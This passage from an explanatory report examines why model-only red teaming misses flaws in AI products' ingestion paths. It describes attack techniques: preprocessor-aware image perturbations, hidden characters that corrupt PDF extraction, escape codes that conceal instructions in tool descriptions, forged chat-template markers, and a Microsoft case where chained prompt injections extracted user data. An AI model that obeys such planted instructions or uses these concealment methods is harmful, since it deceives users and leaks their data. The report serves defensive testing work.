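| Cropping | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |

Sitawarin and colleagues summarise the loss as attacks becoming up to seven times less effective, measured by the size of the change, not the number of queries.

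An attack that ignores the crop makes a larger total change to the image because it also alters pixels at the edge, which the classifier never receives. If the changes are spread evenly over the image, their total size should be 256/224 times as large, or about 14% larger. The measured increases across several attacks were 8% to 16%.

Accounting for the preprocessor restored the attack almost completely for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing. With bilinear resizing, the attack still needed changes about 1.7 times as large as for the classifier alone. Bilinear resizing blends several source pixels into each output pixel, so an attacker has to alter all of them to get the effect of altering one under nearest-neighbour resizing.

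Extra queries did not make up for ignoring the preprocessor. In the tests that tracked progress, attacks that ignored it stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never matched those that accounted for it. Identifying a service's preprocessor took far fewer queries, about 49 on average when the service used a common resizing method and size, and 632 when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. The researchers tried this on models hosted by Hugging Face, where published settings let them check their answers. An attacker who wants to alter many images has to identify the preprocessor only once.

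Accounting for the preprocessor also reduced the necessary change on other classifiers, from 134.2 to 32.3 on EfficientNetV2-Tiny with resizing and from 95.9 to 48.1 on DeiT3-Small with JPEG compression. Because the preprocessing differed, these figures do not show which classifier was more vulnerable.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found a similar problem with attacks developed on one model and tried on another. Earlier studies had often fed the altered images directly to the second model, without its usual resizing and cropping. Restoring those steps made the attacks less effective. Testing only the model can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as miss one, because the product's preprocessing may spoil an attack that works in the laboratory.

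### What a model-only test cannot detect

A model-only test skips the ingestion path, the code that turns a file into model input, and gives prepared input directly to the model and the software that acts on its output. If the developer replaced a sound text extractor with a faulty one, the test results would stay the same, so passing the test is no evidence that the ingestion path is safe.

This would not matter if M behaved safely for every input that any path could produce. That goal is coherent for planted instructions, though current models do not meet it, but it is impossible for false content. In one of Liu and Ming's tests, the page shows the review code LARK-27, but the extractor adds hidden characters and returns LARK-27XQ9. A legitimate page could display LARK-27XQ9, and the extractor would return the same text, so I(x<sub>1</sub>) = I(x<sub>2</sub>) although the two pages show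 different codes.

A model that receives only this text cannot tell the two documents apart. Whatever answer it gives will be wrong for at least one of them, and no training can change that. Giving the model a picture of the page as well might help, but that would change the ingestion path.

A model-only test also leaves out what the user sees. Trail of Bits used escape codes, which control how a terminal displays text, to hide instructions in tool descriptions from the user. A tester could give the same instructions directly to a model and measure whether it obeys, but this would not reveal that the terminal hides them.

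### Where two popular benchmarks insert the attack

*InjecAgent* combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. For each request, the researchers wrote a tool's reply with GPT-4's help and put a placeholder in a field that an outsider could control. In a reply listing a dentist's reviews, for example, the placeholder is in the text of a review. The benchmark's software replaces the placeholder with an attacker's instruction. Each test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool and received this reply, so no tool runs. When an attack has a second step, GPT-4 makes up the first step's result.

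AgentDojo is more realistic. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack, with tools that read and change their data. The agent chooses its own tools, and ordinary code then checks whether, for example, money moved to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark puts the attacker's text in placeholders within realistic content, such as email bodies and file contents, instead of just adding it to the end of a tool's reply.

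AgentDojo's inbox and cloud drive are data structures in a program. One task asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a plain text file. A real supplier would probably send a PDF, and a product would have to decode it and extract the text. AgentDojo skips this step, so the task can't show whether an extractor would return the wrong amount. AgentDojo also uses its own code to format the tool's output before the model receives it, and a product might format the same data differently.

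Both benchmarks still pass text through a chat template and a tokenizer, the last part of the ingestion path, so they can find some flaws in glue code. Zhan and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which forged template markers increased attack success on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. The table compares what each benchmark covers with what happens when a tester uploads a file to a real product.

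| Part of the path | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | Upload to a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| File decoding and text extraction | Skipped | Skipped | Runs |
| Image resizing | Skipped | Skipped | Runs if the product resizes the file |
| Formatting of tool results | Written in advance | Benchmark's own code | Product's code runs if the file arrives through a tool |
| Chat template and tokenizer | Runs | Runs | Runs |

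Even in the last row, the benchmark may use a different template or tokenizer from the product's.

Skipping delivery is sensible for comparing agents, because each one then faces the same text. The attack success rate is misleading only if someone treats it as the rate for a complete product. Debenedetti and colleagues also designed AgentDojo to accept new tools, so a researcher could add one that opens real PDFs with a real extractor.

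### What vendors test

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, which included both standalone models and complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model alone may not work in a production system, and that testers who ignore other components, such as input filters and databases, will probably miss important vulnerabilities. In one operation, the team used a series of prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions, get it to write a script that called them, and extract private user data.

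Another operation found a flaw unrelated to the model in a video-processing application, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, the media library also involved in the vLLM flaw. An attacker could upload a crafted video that made the server send requests to internal resources. The service's operators updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. A test that gave the model prepared frames would not have run the vulnerable code.

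Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing token lengths. The weakness was in how the services transmitted the replies, so fixing it required changing the transmission.

Testing a model directly is still the right way to find weaknesses in its training. The Microsoft team tested a vision-language model that usually refused text requests to produce illegal content but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text on an image. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training. Every product that used the model could inherit the weakness, whatever its ingestion path.

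Anthropic's published tests include agents as well as bare models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and in computer-use settings, without the safeguards that the company adds in production. Testing without them measures the model's own behaviour more clearly, but customers use a different configuration. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

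The prompt injection section of an earlier Anthropic system card, published in June 2026, covers external red teaming, a live bug bounty "across surfaces" (which pays outsiders to find flaws), and tests of coding, computer use and browser use. Tests of computer and browser use normally involve screenshots, so they probably run an image resizer. Coding tests mostly involve text files. An agent could pass all three without anyone checking how the product extracts text from a PDF.

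Results can also change when the same model runs inside a product. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved a model's handling of harmful requests. A test of the model alone would have underestimated the product's safety.

A vendor may not fix a flaw found through its product. Google dismissed reports of invisible text in Gemini as social engineering, and Hugging Face said that altered chat templates were not a vulnerability in its system. A bug bounty with similar rules could reject a valid report about an ingestion path as out of scope.

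### Whether model testing systematically misses these flaws

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent cases of red teaming and the research literature. They found that the term's meaning was often unclear, and argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". This vagueness matters for ingestion because a company can truthfully say that a red team tested its assistant even if the team never uploaded a file.

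Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar range of practice, with some organisations carrying out security assessments that include penetration testing and others evaluating only the generative AI features. They list as an open question how to standardise the practice so that organisations can communicate their methods and findings clearly.

A test cannot find flaws in software it does not run, and both InjecAgent and AgentDojo skip file extraction. It is unproven that red teams systematically skip it too. Showing that would require figures from a range of companies on how many red-team operations sent files through an ingestion path. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify their products by type and their operations by whether they looked for safety or security problems, but they do not report that number.

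Some testers probably do exercise this code. Anyone who uploads a PDF to a chat assistant runs its ingestion software, even without intending to test it. Trail of Bits found its image-scaling attacks by using real products, and Liu and Ming submitted their PDFs through official APIs and web chat. Microsoft's FFmpeg case shows that at least one large vendor has looked for ordinary software flaws in its AI products.

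A thorough test of the path needs a file containing something that the path might handle wrongly. If a tester uploads a PDF with a malicious instruction in plain sight, the extractor runs, but the result mainly reflects how the model responds to the instruction. The file also has to trigger the same processing that real users' files do. A tester who tried only short documents in Gemini's web chat would have missed the gaps that appeared at 120 pages.

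Better models can also limit the harm from flaws that nobody finds. If an agent follows half of the hidden instructions it reads and training reduces this to one in twenty, the attack success rate falls by 90%, even with the same faulty extractor. For an organisation that cannot inspect its vendor's ingestion path, a more resistant model may be the most practical protection. Such a model does not help with false content that looks legitimate or with a decoder that runs an attacker's code.

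### What a test of the whole path would record

A useful record would let someone else repeat the test and identify which component caused the result. The table lists what the record would need to contain.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact file | Saving or converting a copy can remove the feature under test |
| Software versions and settings | A library update can open or close a flaw |
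| Entry point and date | The API, cloud host and web chat may process the same file differently, and a vendor can change any of them |
| The user's view | A mismatch is visible only by comparison with what a person would see |
| The exact input to the model | It shows whether delivery succeeded |
| The model's answer and any tool calls | They help to separate recovery from action |

The record of which software a product uses has to be specific. Liu and Ming tested seven PDF loaders available in LangChain on a page that displayed "ABC". Three returned "ABC", one returned "CAB", two returned the font's internal glyph names and one returned nothing. Another tester who knew only that a product uses LangChain would not know which result to expect.

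The input record should include the images at their final size, the extracted text and the token IDs. The text alone is not enough because the same characters can reach the model as different tokens. Zhan and colleagues note that testers cannot check this difference through an API that accepts only text. For a hosted service, usually only the vendor can record the tokens.

Outsiders can still learn something about delivery by testing with harmless markers and unaltered copies of the same documents, as Liu and Ming did. If a false answer appears only with the altered file, the tester can be much more confident that the file caused it.

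A complete record makes a failed attack easier to interpret. If the planted text is missing from the model's input, the ingestion path stopped it. If the text is present but the model cannot repeat it when asked, the model probably failed to recover it. If the model can repeat the text but does not follow it, the attack failed at the action stage. A developer who saw only the final answer might credit the model's training when the extractor had timed out, as LM Studio's did on three of Liu and Ming's files.

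Developers would need to repeat the test after changing the model, a library or the way users submit files. A small fixed set of harmless files would make this practical, because the extractor and resizer can be checked without running the model. Those checks should give the same result whenever the software and settings are the same. The model's response varies more, so testing it takes repeated trials.
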